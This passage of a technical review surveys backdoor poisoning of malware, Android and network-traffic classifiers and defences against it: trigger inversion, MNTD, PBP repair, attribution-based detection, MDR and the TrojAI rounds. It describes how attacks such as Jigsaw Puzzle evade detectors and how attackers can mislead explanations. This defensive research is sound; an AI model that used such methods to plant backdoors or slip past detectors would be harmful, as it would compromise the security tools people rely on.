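Searching by family has problems too. The 13 largest families account for 80% of the malware, and some families have only one sample, which can't show whether a change works generally. Families also differ naturally in how easily they pass for benign. For example, the team found that Airpush samples usually have many malicious features, which makes their labels harder to change. It is easier to find one small change that works on a group of similar samples than one that works on all malware, so searching by family would probably turn up more natural triggers. An attacker could also divide a family into smaller groups and plant a different backdoor for each.

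The defender may already have suitable samples for finding the trigger. In one test, the training set included about two-thirds of the target family's samples, correctly labeled "malware", and the backdoor still worked at least 88% of the time. In another, triggers made from 2015–2016 samples got 48–89% of malware from 2017–2020 past the model, depending on the family, counting only samples it would otherwise have caught. So old samples the defender already has might be enough to find a trigger intended for newer ones.

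### Recognizing backdoored models with MNTD

MNTD, the classifier trained to recognize backdoored models, is a useful comparison because it doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger. For the Android tests, Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 clean models and 2,304 with randomly chosen triggers. MNTD feeds 100 artificial inputs to each model and learns which output patterns indicate a backdoor. Query tuning, an optional step, adjusts the inputs to make the outputs of clean and backdoored models easier to distinguish.

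The table gives the results with query tuning.

| Backdoor | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, made from typical benign features | Android, feature space | 0.96 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Android, feature space | 0.52–0.55 |
| Explanation-guided | Android, realizable trigger | 0.86 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Android, realizable trigger | 0.51–0.52 |
| Explanation-guided | Windows (EMBER) | 0.92 |

The preprint contrasts the 0.92 for the explanation-guided attack with the results for Jigsaw Puzzle, but the two come from different kinds of software. Comparing the Android results is fairer, and the difference is still large.

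Jigsaw Puzzle may also be harder to detect because it used less poisoned data, 0.1–0.2% in these tests compared with 4% for the explanation-guided backdoor. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of protecting a single family.

MNTD's training also used better information about the other backdoors than about Jigsaw Puzzle. It trained on triggers made from typical benign features to detect the ordinary backdoor, and on triggers made from the 309 hardware and permission features to detect the explanation-guided one. However, its AUC against Jigsaw Puzzle stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 even when it was given the exact list of 2,171 features available to that attack.

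STRIP, which mixes a suspicious input with clean ones, followed the same pattern. Its AUC was 0.80 on inputs with the ordinary trigger and below 0.5 on those with Jigsaw Puzzle triggers. An ordinary backdoor in an Android classifier evidently leaves traces that some detectors can pick up, and a better trigger search might find those traces too.

MNTD doesn't identify the trigger, however, and it required training more than 4,600 models, while Neural Cleanse works on one model at a time.

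### Other attempts, including network traffic

Few published studies seem to have tried trigger inversion on security classifiers. Apparently no one has repeated Yang and colleagues' comparison, although a similar test in an appendix would be easy to miss. The closest malware experiment is Tian and colleagues' search, which worked only after they removed sparse values from the training data.

Spelter and colleagues' search is the clearest example for network traffic. Natural triggers hid the planted one, as they did on Android. Comparing the model with a trusted baseline helped by showing which features had become more influential than they should be. Yang and colleagues compared only the total number of features, so they would have missed a similar change in individual features.

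*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) tests activation clustering as a defence against backdoors in traffic classifiers. The method takes traffic that the model has classified as benign, including attack traffic with the trigger, and checks whether the benign and attack traffic form separate groups in the values of the network's last hidden layer. This can show that the model processes the two kinds of traffic differently, but it requires traffic that already contains the trigger and doesn't describe the trigger. When Yang and colleagues tried activation clustering on the Jigsaw Puzzle training data, the recommended size threshold marked the entire malware class as poisoned, although they had poisoned only benign apps. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) does identify a planted value in traffic data, but it uses feature contributions instead of inversion.

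Some traffic triggers would be especially hard to invert. The attack in *TrojanFlow* generates a different trigger for each sample and trains the trigger generator together with the classifier. Neural Cleanse uses a single mask and pattern, so it can't represent triggers that vary by sample. FeatureRE and UNICORN might be able to, but they would have to be adapted to flow records.

### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

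If reconstruction is this difficult, a defender might prefer to remove the backdoor without identifying its trigger. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a method for a defender with a suspicious neural network and a small set of clean, labelled samples.

Their method depends on batch normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through a network and record the mean and variance of those values during training. If some of the training files contained a trigger, they influenced that record too. The repair has four steps:

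1. Train a new network from scratch on the clean samples, with the loss L<sub>ce</sub> + α·L<sub>align</sub>. The first term penalizes wrong labels. The second penalizes differences between the mean and variance in each layer and those in the suspicious model, and α sets its weight.
2. Mark the weights with the largest gradients during this training. These had the most influence on making the new network resemble the suspicious one, so they are likely to be involved in the backdoor. The new network has then served its purpose.
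3. Add random noise to the suspicious model's weights, which forces the model to relearn part of its task.
4. Continue training that model on the clean samples, but reverse the updates to the marked weights on every other pass.

The reversed updates push the marked weights away from their old behaviour, and the normal passes between them limit the damage to the model's ordinary classification.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on the explanation-guided attack and on Jigsaw Puzzle, with 0.5–5% poisoned data. The Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor protected Kuguo, the largest family. The table gives the results when the defender has clean samples equal to 10% of the training data.

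| | Windows, explanation-guided | Android, Jigsaw Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before repair | 99% | 83–100% |
| ASR after ordinary further training | over 99% | 82–100% |
| ASR after PBP | 15–18% | 1–13% |
| Accuracy before repair | 99% | 98.5–98.6% |
| Accuracy after PBP | 96–97% | about 97% |

The paper's abstract describes a reduction from 100% to almost 0%, but only the best Android results match that. On Windows, about one triggered sample in six still evades detection. The five other fine-tuning methods in the comparison did far worse, all leaving the Windows backdoor working more than 99% of the time.

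The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks, because the error rate rose from about 1% to 3.5% on Windows and roughly doubled on Android. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to benign files that the repaired model labels as malware, which for an antivirus product means blocking legitimate software. Twenty more passes of ordinary training brought the Android models back to 97.5–98.2% accuracy, with an ASR of 8% or less.

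The Windows result should also be compared with that of a clean model. The explanation-guided trigger got 70% of malware past an unpoisoned model, so it was largely a natural trigger. Reducing its success to 15–18% therefore did more than undo the poisoning. The repair may have made the model more likely to call any file malicious, which would fit with the extra false alarms. The Jigsaw Puzzle trigger, in contrast, worked on only 0.01% of the target malware in a clean Android model, so removing it is a clearer test of repair.

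Jigsaw Puzzle was harder to detect than the explanation-guided backdoor but easier to remove. With 2% poisoned data, two of the competing fine-tuning methods also reduced its attack success rate to almost zero, though they failed at 0.5%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the 0.1% poisoning rate that Yang and colleagues normally used.

PBP can work with few samples, but they have to be varied. On Android, just under 1,000 clean samples reduced the ASR to 4% or less but lowered accuracy to between 91% and 96%. When the samples covered only 1% of the malware families, the backdoor still worked every time. Covering 10% of the families, about 30 in this test, reduced the ASR to 0.6%. The method also assumes that none of these samples are poisoned. It needs batch normalization layers, so it can't repair a tree ensemble like the original EMBER model.

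The results give good reason to think that a buyer with a neural network may not need to reconstruct the trigger. But a vendor whose data feed was poisoned would still have the poisoned files in its training set, so it would have to repair every new version of the model.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering could improve their PBP method by identifying the neurons involved in the backdoor more accurately. Tian and colleagues successfully repaired a model using a partly correct trigger, which suggests that even a partial reconstruction could help.

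## Experiments that locate triggers by feature attribution

Feature attribution has exposed planted triggers in network-traffic classifiers, where an expert can say what most features ought to do.

### Plotting one feature at a time

Bachl and colleagues planted their time-to-live backdoor in a neural network and a random forest, using two public datasets of normal and attack traffic.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Backdoor success |
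|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | 99.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Neural network, UNSW-NB15 | 98.9% | 82.9% | 99.8% |
| Random forest, CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Neural network, CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% |

They then looked for the backdoor with partial dependence plots. Such a plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To get the value at *w*, the defender sets feature *i* to *w* in every flow, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions:

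PDP<sub>i</sub>(w) = E[f(X<sub>1</sub>, …, w, …, X<sub>n</sub>)]

Suppose a model gives three flows attack probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. If setting one feature to 0.3 changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the average falls to about 0.07, and the curve dips sharply at 0.3.

The standard deviation of the time-to-live within a flow revealed the backdoor. Changing the first packet's time-to-live by one gives a flow of *n* packets a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/n, which is 0.3 for ten packets and about 0.1 for a hundred. In the plot for the neural network trained on CIC-IDS-2017, the predicted chance of an attack dropped sharply at certain low values of this feature. An expert would expect the feature to have almost no effect, since the time-to-live hardly ever varies in normal traffic.

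Partial dependence plots have a known weakness when features depend on one another. Setting the standard deviation to 0.3 while leaving the minimum and maximum equal describes a flow that can't exist, and training does little to determine how a model responds to such inputs. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots try to avoid this. They use only flows whose value is already close to *w*, and measure how the output changes as the feature moves slightly:

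d/dw ALE<sub>i</sub>(w) = E[∂f/∂X<sub>i</sub> | X<sub>i</sub> = w]

Adding up these slopes across the feature's range gives the curve. Bachl's team estimated each slope from the ten flows with the closest values. On clean data, this may not reveal the trigger, because only 965 flows in CIC-IDS-2017 and seven in UNSW-NB15 have a time-to-live that varies. Any ten flows from UNSW-NB15 must therefore include some with a constant time-to-live.

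The experiment shows that a backdoor can be visible in such a plot, but the team already knew which feature to examine. They show the notch only for the neural network, although they say the approach works with any classifier.

A defender going through all the plots would also find false leads. The plots for the *average* time-to-live looked just as odd for both the neural network and the random forest, although nobody had planted that pattern. Attack and normal traffic had different time-to-live values in both datasets, probably because of how the datasets' creators generated the traffic. Bachl and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit either the backdoor or this unplanted pattern, and they advise against giving a model features it doesn't need.

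A plot of one feature can also miss a trigger that depends on a combination of features. If a backdoor works only when two features both have unusual values, setting one of them hardly changes the average prediction, because nearly every flow still has a normal value for the other.

### Clustering the contributions

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) uses the same kind of trigger. Its method examines all the features at once, without needing to know beforehand which one is suspicious.

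It relies on a property of networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any single input, the inactive neurons drop out and the rest of the network is a linear function. For example, a made-up network might have two features, *a* and *b*, and two hidden neurons that compute 2a − b and b − 3a before the ReLU is applied. Its output is the second neuron's value minus three times the first's. When a = 1 and b = 0.5, the first neuron gives 1.5 and the second gives zero, because b − 3a is negative. The output is therefore −3(2a − b), or −6a + 3b.

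The contribution of feature *j* to the prediction for input *i* is its slope times its value:

φ<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>ij</sub>

Here *a* contributes −6 and *b* contributes +1.5. These contributions are quicker to compute than SHAP scores, but they measure each feature against zero instead of its average. A feature with a similar value in every flow can therefore contribute a lot in all of them. The method next compares groups of flows, which largely cancels out this effect.

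1. Run the data, including the poisoned flows, through the network and compute every feature's contribution for each flow. The team kept only flows that the model called benign, since those are where a backdoored attack would end up.
2. Reduce the contributions to a few dimensions with kernel PCA, a technique for finding the main patterns in data. The version used here compares the relative pattern of contributions and ignores their overall size.
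3. Group the flows with HDBSCAN, the clustering method that Severi's team had tried on poisoned malware.
4. Treat the largest cluster as normal. For each feature, take the difference between its average contribution in another cluster and in the largest one, square it, and rank the features by the result.
5. Inspect the top features by hand, looking for repeated values or constant offsets.
6. If a feature looks like a trigger, find the network paths that the suspicious cluster commonly uses and set the first-layer weights leading from that feature into those paths to zero. The model needs no retraining.

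A path here is a chain of weights from a feature through active neurons to the output. There are so many paths that the team counted only those that a cluster used more than 50 times. The team accepts that some of the deleted weights may also matter for clean traffic.

### Two tests on simulated office traffic

The flows came from the Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Netflow Data Set*, which the study calls AIT-IDSv2. It records eight simulated small-company networks, each with several days of artificial office activity followed by an attack. The attacks included scanning, password cracking and data theft. The classifier had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights.

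The study reports 1,919,881 flows in total, of which 60,360 are malicious and 1,874,880 are benign. The malicious and benign counts add up to 1,935,240, which is 15,359 more than the stated total, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The discrepancy is under 1% of the data and doesn't affect the comparisons below.

The team put the trigger in 1% of the flows, half of them benign and half malicious, and relabelled the malicious ones "benign". In the first experiment, the trigger set the maximum time-to-live to 66. In the second, it also set the minimum to 61. Values in the clean data ranged from 62 to 64.

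| | One feature | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered flows in the suspicious cluster | 3,233 of 3,236 | 3,143 of 3,573 |
| Other flows in that cluster | 0 | 0 |
| Untriggered attacks caught, before removal | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Untriggered attacks caught, after removal | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Triggered attacks caught, before removal | 5.2% | 0% |
| Triggered attacks caught, after removal | 90.9% | 90.5% |

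The method ranked the planted features highest in both experiments, and removing their weights almost completely eliminated the backdoor. Bachl's team had failed to remove the backdoor by pruning whole neurons. They found that most neurons responded partly to the trigger and partly to ordinary traffic, so there was no separate group to prune. Deleting individual weights leading from the trigger feature avoids that problem.

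The study's accuracy figures before and after backdoor removal probably rest on few attacks, since all of them are consistent with a sample of 10,000 flows containing 231 attacks. If so, a single attack accounts for about 0.4 percentage points. That is enough attacks to show that the backdoor stopped working, but too few to measure a small loss of accuracy.

The detection figures may also be optimistic. The two clusters contained about 42,000 flows in each experiment. Roughly 8% of these flows had the trigger, although the team had planted it in only 1% of the data. A defender who clusters an ordinary sample would be looking for a much smaller group of triggered flows.

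### What made the traffic tests easy

Both studies put the trigger in the time-to-live, which has a plain meaning and little legitimate value for recognizing attacks. An analyst who sees it at the top of a ranking has good reason to be suspicious, but would learn much less from seeing one of EMBER's hashed bins there. Because the time-to-live has so little legitimate value, deleting the weights also did little harm to detection. Deletion could do more harm if a malware trigger used the number of sections in a file, since a classifier may rely on that feature to recognize malware.

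The Norwegian team's trigger values were also outside the normal range. Listing the values of the maximum time-to-live would have revealed the 66s without attribution. In the second experiment, the untriggered flows have identical counts for the minimum and the maximum at every value, which suggests that the two never differed within a flow. Checking for flows where they differ would probably have found every triggered flow. The team leaves comparisons with other methods to future work, and it would be useful to include a simple check like this.

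The trigger used only one or two features. Adding the second feature reduced the difference between the clusters, and 430 triggered flows ended up in the normal cluster. The team acknowledges that its method may be weaker against triggers with more features, though one dataset isn't enough to establish a trend. Ranking features by contribution could put the wrong ones first when a trigger is spread over twenty features, as in the earlier example.

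The flipped labels probably helped too. An attack labelled "benign" has little except the trigger to justify its label, so training pushes the model to give the trigger a large weight. Under clean-label poisoning, the file's other features already support the label. The study's attacker, by contrast, can flip labels, for example by uploading a poisoned dataset to a public site or bribing the people labelling it.

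Most importantly, the data contained triggered samples. SentiNet also requires these, and a buyer usually doesn't have them. Even with such samples, the method can't distinguish a planted trigger from a strong accidental correlation, so it still requires the inspection in step 5.

### Malware training data

*Make Data Reliable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test on malware. Its method, MDR, is for a vendor facing clean-label poisoning. MDR looks for files that share an unusual number of the features that make them look harmless, so the trigger need not have the highest attribution score in any one file.

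MDR first discards features that hardly vary. It then trains a stand-in model and uses SHAP to list, for each file, the feature values that push the prediction most strongly towards "benign". It counts how many of these values each pair of files shares, and builds a network in which files that share more have stronger links. Finally, it divides the network using the Louvain algorithm, which looks for communities whose members are linked more strongly to one another than to other files.

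Ordinary software forms communities too, so MDR tests what holds each one together. It copies the shared values into malware samples and checks how far the model's malware score falls. The community that lowers the score most is the suspicious one. To identify the trigger, MDR goes through combinations of that community's shared values and gives each combination the score

occurrences in the suspicious community / occurrences elsewhere

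A combination that occurs in 600 files in the community scores 200 if it occurs in three files elsewhere, but 0.2 if it occurs in 3,000 files elsewhere, no matter how harmless it makes a file look. MDR takes the combination with the highest score as the trigger and deletes every file that contains it.

*Make Data Reliable* reports that MDR removed over 99% of the poisoned samples and less than 0.1% of the others from two datasets poisoned with different attack strategies. General-purpose filters did much worse against the combined strategy in Severi's 2020 experiments. The MDR result is the best evidence that attribution can help to locate a trigger in malware data.

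The removal rate doesn't measure how much of the trigger MDR recovered. If three of a trigger's sixteen values never occur together in unpoisoned files, those three are enough to find every poisoned file. This hardly matters to a vendor cleaning its data, but it might matter to someone who wants to recognize the trigger in future malware.

Counting shared values could also help find triggers spread across many features. Twenty features with weak scores would not stand out in one file, but thousands of files sharing the same twenty would form a noticeable group. This works only if the features score highly enough to get onto each file's list. MDR could also choose the wrong community, because files from one software publisher share many benign-looking values, and copying those into malware might lower its score more than the trigger does.

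Other defences use clustering without trying to identify the trigger. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) clusters training data on selected features and gradually isolates the suspicious groups. The paper tests this method on network flows and malware.

No published experiment seems to have used attribution to recover a planted trigger in Android apps. This is surprising, because Drebin's features have readable names and an experimenter would know which ones the trigger used. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants triggers in image classifiers and uses their known positions to score attribution methods. A similar benchmark for malware could measure how many of the trigger's features rank in the top 10 or 50 by attribution, for triggers of different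 sizes.

### Explanations built from impossible traffic

Attribution methods usually work by changing an input and watching the model's output. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) ask whether the changed inputs obey the rules of network traffic. They consider four kinds of rule:

- Each feature must have a permitted value. A duration can't be negative, for example.
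- Related features must be in the right order, such as maximum ≥ mean ≥ minimum.
- Features that belong to one protocol must be zero for the others. A flow that doesn't use TCP can't have TCP flags.
- Calculated features must match the values they come from. A range must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

The standard methods don't enforce these rules. LIME, for instance, makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Some of the copies may be impossible flows, and the classifier's arbitrary responses to them can affect the explanation. The audit doesn't measure how often this happens and leaves that to future work.

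Instead, they built versions of LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods that respect the rules to varying degrees, and compared them with the originals on four traffic datasets. Their version of LIME repairs each altered copy before the model sees it. In six of twelve combinations of model and dataset, standard LIME named the same top features every time it ran. With the repaired copies, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. In the other six combinations, the average overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.58. Perfect agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right.

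To test whether features with high scores mattered, the audit also replaced them with their average values and measured the drop in the model's output. For LIME, the correlation between score and drop changed sign in five of the twelve combinations. SHAP's results changed much less. It is hard to say which version of LIME was more accurate, because replacing a feature with its average can itself create an impossible flow.

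One of the audit's tests resembles trigger localization. The team altered flows to make a neural network misclassify them, repaired the altered flows, and checked whether the highest-ranked feature was one that the attack had changed. It was about 6% of the time for LIME and never for SHAP. The rule-following versions of LIME and SHAP reached 15% and 4%. The network was not poisoned, and a planted trigger should be easier to find because the model has learned to respond to it. The low rates still suggest that the top-ranked feature may not be one an attacker changed.

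### Rules can also hide a trigger

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an explanation method tries only valid inputs, it gives the same explanation for any two models that respond identically to all those inputs. This is desirable for ordinary explanations, since a model's behaviour on impossible traffic shouldn't matter.

For the same reason, a defender may miss a backdoor. If a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one on every input without the trigger, a method that never tries an input with the trigger must give both models the same explanation. Real backdoored models differ slightly from clean ones even on ordinary inputs, but the differences may be too small to notice. A defender with only clean data therefore needs a method that tries unusual values.

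The plot that exposed Bachl's backdoor used impossible flows, with a positive standard deviation but equal minimum and maximum, and so reached values that almost never occur in clean traffic. It would be better to test unusual but possible flows by changing all the linked features together. Filtering out everything unlike the training data would be a mistake, because a time-to-live of 66 is valid even if no clean flow in the dataset has it.

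### Shared credit in executables

The features of a Windows program depend on one another even more than those of a network flow. Compressing the program's code, for example, changes its byte counts, entropy and text strings together. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines how this dependence affects the two main versions of SHAP.

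Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features with values from other files. It might combine one program's byte counts with another's entropy, and so query the model about a file that couldn't exist. Conditional SHAP instead uses values that are likely given the known features. This avoids most impossible files, but it can credit a feature the model ignores if that feature helps predict one the model uses.

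Suppose *m* features always reveal one another's values, and the model uses only the first. Whichever of them becomes known first settles the prediction, and the rest add nothing. Each comes first in 1/m of the possible orders, so each gets the same score:

φ<sub>j</sub> = (prediction − average prediction) / m

When features are fully related, the one the model uses scores no higher than the others. The problem is milder when features are only partly related, but an unused feature's score can then change sign if the dataset changes.

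This matters for realizable triggers because they have side-effect features. If a rare trigger feature lowers a model's output by 6 and nineteen side-effect features always accompany it, conditional SHAP would give each of the twenty a score of about −0.3. A trigger for which the model depends on a single feature would then look the same as one spread over twenty. The extra features could still help a vendor identify the edited files when cleaning its data, but they would mislead a defender who wanted to know which weights to delete.

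Mohseni's team tested the effect on EMBER. When they added one exact copy of each of twenty features, the originals lost 49.5% of their total SHAP score in a LightGBM model, almost exactly the half that the formula predicts. The results were less regular with XGBoost, another type of tree ensemble, where some groups of features lost over 80% of their score and others gained slightly as the team varied the number of copies. Accuracy didn't change.

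The duplicate columns probably changed the models as well as the explanations, although Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed and attribute the shift to the explanation method. A tree ensemble chooses between duplicate columns during training, and they explain XGBoost's results by how it makes that choice. Either way, a defender who ranks single features would see a weakened signal from the trigger, and grouping related features first might restore some of it.

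Even a method that handles dependence well works only if the model hasn't been trained to defeat it. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls training can make a model produce misleading explanations, including in Android malware detection.

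## The TrojAI benchmark rounds on PDFs, Android apps, traffic and binaries

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who tested a defence also chose the backdoors it had to find. In the TrojAI programme, research teams wrote the detectors, and a separate evaluation group, which included the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained the models to test them on. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the programme in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, roughly half of them backdoored. Most of the models classify images or process text, and 2,388 come from the five security rounds described here.

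The programme assumed that an organization receives a finished model from someone else and wants to check it before use. It did little work on finding poisoned samples in training data, so its results matter more to a buyer than to a vendor whose data feed has been poisoned. Reese, who managed the programme, told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that he hoped it would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models.

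### Testing on hidden models

Each round covers one task and has three sets of models. NIST released the training set and identified which of its models were backdoored. Teams used this set to build a detector that takes a model and returns the probability that it has a backdoor. They packaged the detector to run unattended, and NIST ran it on the test set, using isolated machines with no internet access.

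The teams saw their scores but not the test models. NIST withheld the models so that teams couldn't study them by hand, because the programme wanted automatic detection. A team could still tune its detector by trial and error, since it could submit a new version about every 12 hours. NIST kept a third set, the holdout models, to check for this.

Besides AUC, NIST measured cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) averaged over the models, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. The target in early rounds was 0.345. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% probability of being backdoored scores 4.6 on that model, so a few confident mistakes can make the average much worse even if the detector ranks most models correctly. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure for this reason.

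### The five rounds

| Round | What the model reads | Where the trigger goes | Training, test and holdout models | Average model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF, December 2022 | 135 features of a document | 3 to 30 features | 120, 120, 120 | 0.2 MB |
| Android, November 2023 | A reduced set of Drebin features | Hardware and permission features | 120, 120, 120 | 8 MB |
| Traffic, February 2024 | First 784 bytes of a session | Payload bytes | 48, 48, 48 | 61 MB |
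| Traffic, March 2024 | The same, with randomized addresses | Payload bytes | 384, 48, 48 | 61 MB |
| Windows packers, August 2024 | Raw bytes of a program | A new section | 120, 462, 462 | 3 MB |

The **PDF** classifiers are small neural networks with two to seven layers. They take as input properties such as the number of pages and JavaScript objects, and were trained on 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious documents. To plant a backdoor, the organizers used SHAP on a clean model to find its most influential features. The trigger set between 3 and 30 of those features to either their most common or their rarest values, and the organizers added it to some of the harmless documents without changing the labels. They kept an altered sample only if a software tool confirmed that its features could belong to a valid PDF.

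Reese and colleagues appear to have swapped the names of two strategies, calling the common-value one MinPopulation and the rare-value one CountAbsSHAP. Severi's team introduced both in a 2020 paper, where MinPopulation picks the rarest values and CountAbsSHAP picks common values that have little influence on the model.

The Android models are simple neural networks trained on Drebin's collection of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps from 2010 to 2012. The trigger can use only the hardware and permission entries in an app's manifest, which an attacker can easily add.

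The organizers wanted this round to be difficult, so they first tried existing detectors on candidate models. The most successful, a gradient-based classifier, had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the combined greedy strategy, which builds triggers from values that already occur together in harmless apps. Such triggers had made poisoned files hard to find in the earlier malware experiments, and here they also made the poisoned model hard to recognize. The description of the round omits how many released models used this strategy, so it is unclear how much of that difficulty remained in the final test.

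**Botnet traffic.** In the two traffic rounds, models classify a session as either ordinary use of programs such as Gmail and Skype or a botnet receiving commands. The models are ResNets, a standard type of image network, and they read the first 784 bytes of a session as a 28 × 28 grid of grey pixels. Methods from image research can therefore run on them with few changes, but a preference for compact triggers makes little sense because the grid has no real geometry. For example, bytes 28 and 29 are neighbours in the session but sit at opposite edges of the grid.

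The trigger goes only into the payload, the part of a packet that carries its content. This keeps the packet headers valid, but the traffic may no longer work, since changing payload bytes could corrupt a botnet's command.

The second round randomized the hardware and network addresses in each packet because models could otherwise learn to recognize particular machines. An address that a model associates with harmless traffic would be a natural trigger, and a trigger search on the first round's models might find that address instead of the planted trigger.

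**Windows packers.** A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it when it runs. The models in this round use the MalConv design and identify which packer produced a malware sample. The organizers planted the trigger by adding a section with an arbitrary byte sequence to the program. The trigger makes a backdoored model more likely to output "upx", the name of a common packer.

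This round is further from the usual malware problem than the others, because the trigger doesn't make malware look harmless. It is also the only one of the five rounds with more than two classes, so Neural Cleanse's outlier test could work in principle.

### Reading the weights

The best-documented scores come from a method that classifies models by their weights, without searching for a trigger. A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) summarized the weights in each layer with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and matrix norms, then trained an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to distinguish clean from backdoored models using these statistics.

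For example, a small clean layer might have the weights 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.4. Poisoning might change the last one to −2.4, so that one rare feature can override the others. The minimum falls from −0.4 to −2.4, and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) rises from 0.55 to 2.43. A classifier trained on many models can learn that such values suggest poisoning.

| ICSI's results | Probable round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
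|---|---|---|---|
| Malware Detection I | PDF | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Malware Detection II | Android | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware Detection III | Traffic | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The final report doesn't match these three names to datasets, but it lists the round for each. Malware Detection I is round 12, the number NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* gives the PDF models. The other two, rounds 17 and 18, fall between a game-playing round from August 2023 and a language-model round from April 2024, which leaves Android and traffic. Round 18 could be either of the two traffic datasets. The results also don't specify whether the scores come from the hidden models.

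The method is fast, taking 9 to 12 minutes for all the models in each of these rounds. On traffic, its cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 that a constant prediction of 50% would give. It ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but the probabilities it assigned were far too extreme when it was wrong.

Another team, SRI International, got much lower scores from the PDF models' weights. Its detector had an AUC of 0.67 when it used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues in each layer, and 0.80 when it applied a neural network to the raw weights. Both versions ignore the order of the neurons, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what a model does, and an attacker could shuffle them to evade detection. They also ignore the order of the layers, which SRI suggests may have been a mistake.

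SRI's AUC rose to 0.91 when SRI used gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the model's answers. SRI computed them on inputs with added triggers. The triggers were apparently guesses, since SRI notes that such inputs may not activate the real backdoor.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego proposed a simpler test that can work without example models. The last layer of a network has a row of weights for each class. They found that the target class's row tends to have an unusually large sum, because the network has to assign very different inputs to that class once they carry the trigger. The test looks for this outlier with Dixon's Q, the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour, divided by the full range. Row sums of 10, 11, 12 and 20 give a Q of 8/10, or 0.8. With only two classes, the gap equals the full range, so Q is always 1.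 The test has the same problem as Neural Cleanse on models whose only classes are "malware" and "benign".

### Reading the attributions

In the PDF round, researchers at Boston University reached an AUC of up to 0.99 using feature attribution. They computed attributions for models known to be clean or backdoored, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. One version multiplied each feature's value by its gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes with that feature. Another used integrated gradients, which give feature *j* the score

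(x<sub>j</sub> − x′<sub>j</sub>) × the average gradient for *j* on the straight line from x′ to x

Here *x* is the input and *x*′ is a baseline, such as a vector of zeros. Averaging the gradient along the line between them helps when the gradient at *x* is close to zero, which can happen when the model assigns its prediction a probability near 1.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for yes/no features. Suppose a trigger permission P has a weight of −5 in a linear Android model. A clean app doesn't have P, so its value is 0. With a baseline of zeros, P's attribution is then also 0 in every clean app, even though the slope is still −5. PDF features such as page counts are usually above zero, so the Boston method might lose less information on PDFs than on Android apps.

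### SRI's scores on Android and traffic

Reese and colleagues list SRI's results for Android and the first traffic round in their chapter on trigger inversion. SRI's detector had an AUC of 0.99 and a cross-entropy of 0.29 on Android, and an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 0.65 on traffic. The detector may not have reconstructed any triggers, so the Android result is not clear evidence that trigger inversion almost solved that round.

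The chapter doesn't describe what SRI computed in either round, but it does describe SRI's method for game-playing agents, whose scores are in the same table. That method computes the slope of each of the agent's outputs with respect to each input, using ordinary game situations. A classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents is then used to find suspicious patterns in these slopes. Reese and colleagues state that this method performs no explicit trigger inversion, so a method's inclusion in the table doesn't show that it reconstructs triggers.

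SRI had worked this way before. Its early code, *Trinity TrojAI*, could describe a model by its attributions or by the results of a trigger search, and fed both kinds of description to a trained classifier. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) looked for a few neurons with unusually high attributions for wrong decisions. The version published in 2023 reports a 23.5% improvement over trigger reconstruction on four TrojAI benchmarks.

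SRI's Android detector may well have used slopes or attributions too. Slopes would suit Android because they can reveal a trigger permission that no clean app has. But this is a guess based on SRI's other work, and the 0.99 shouldn't count as evidence that trigger inversion works on Android apps.

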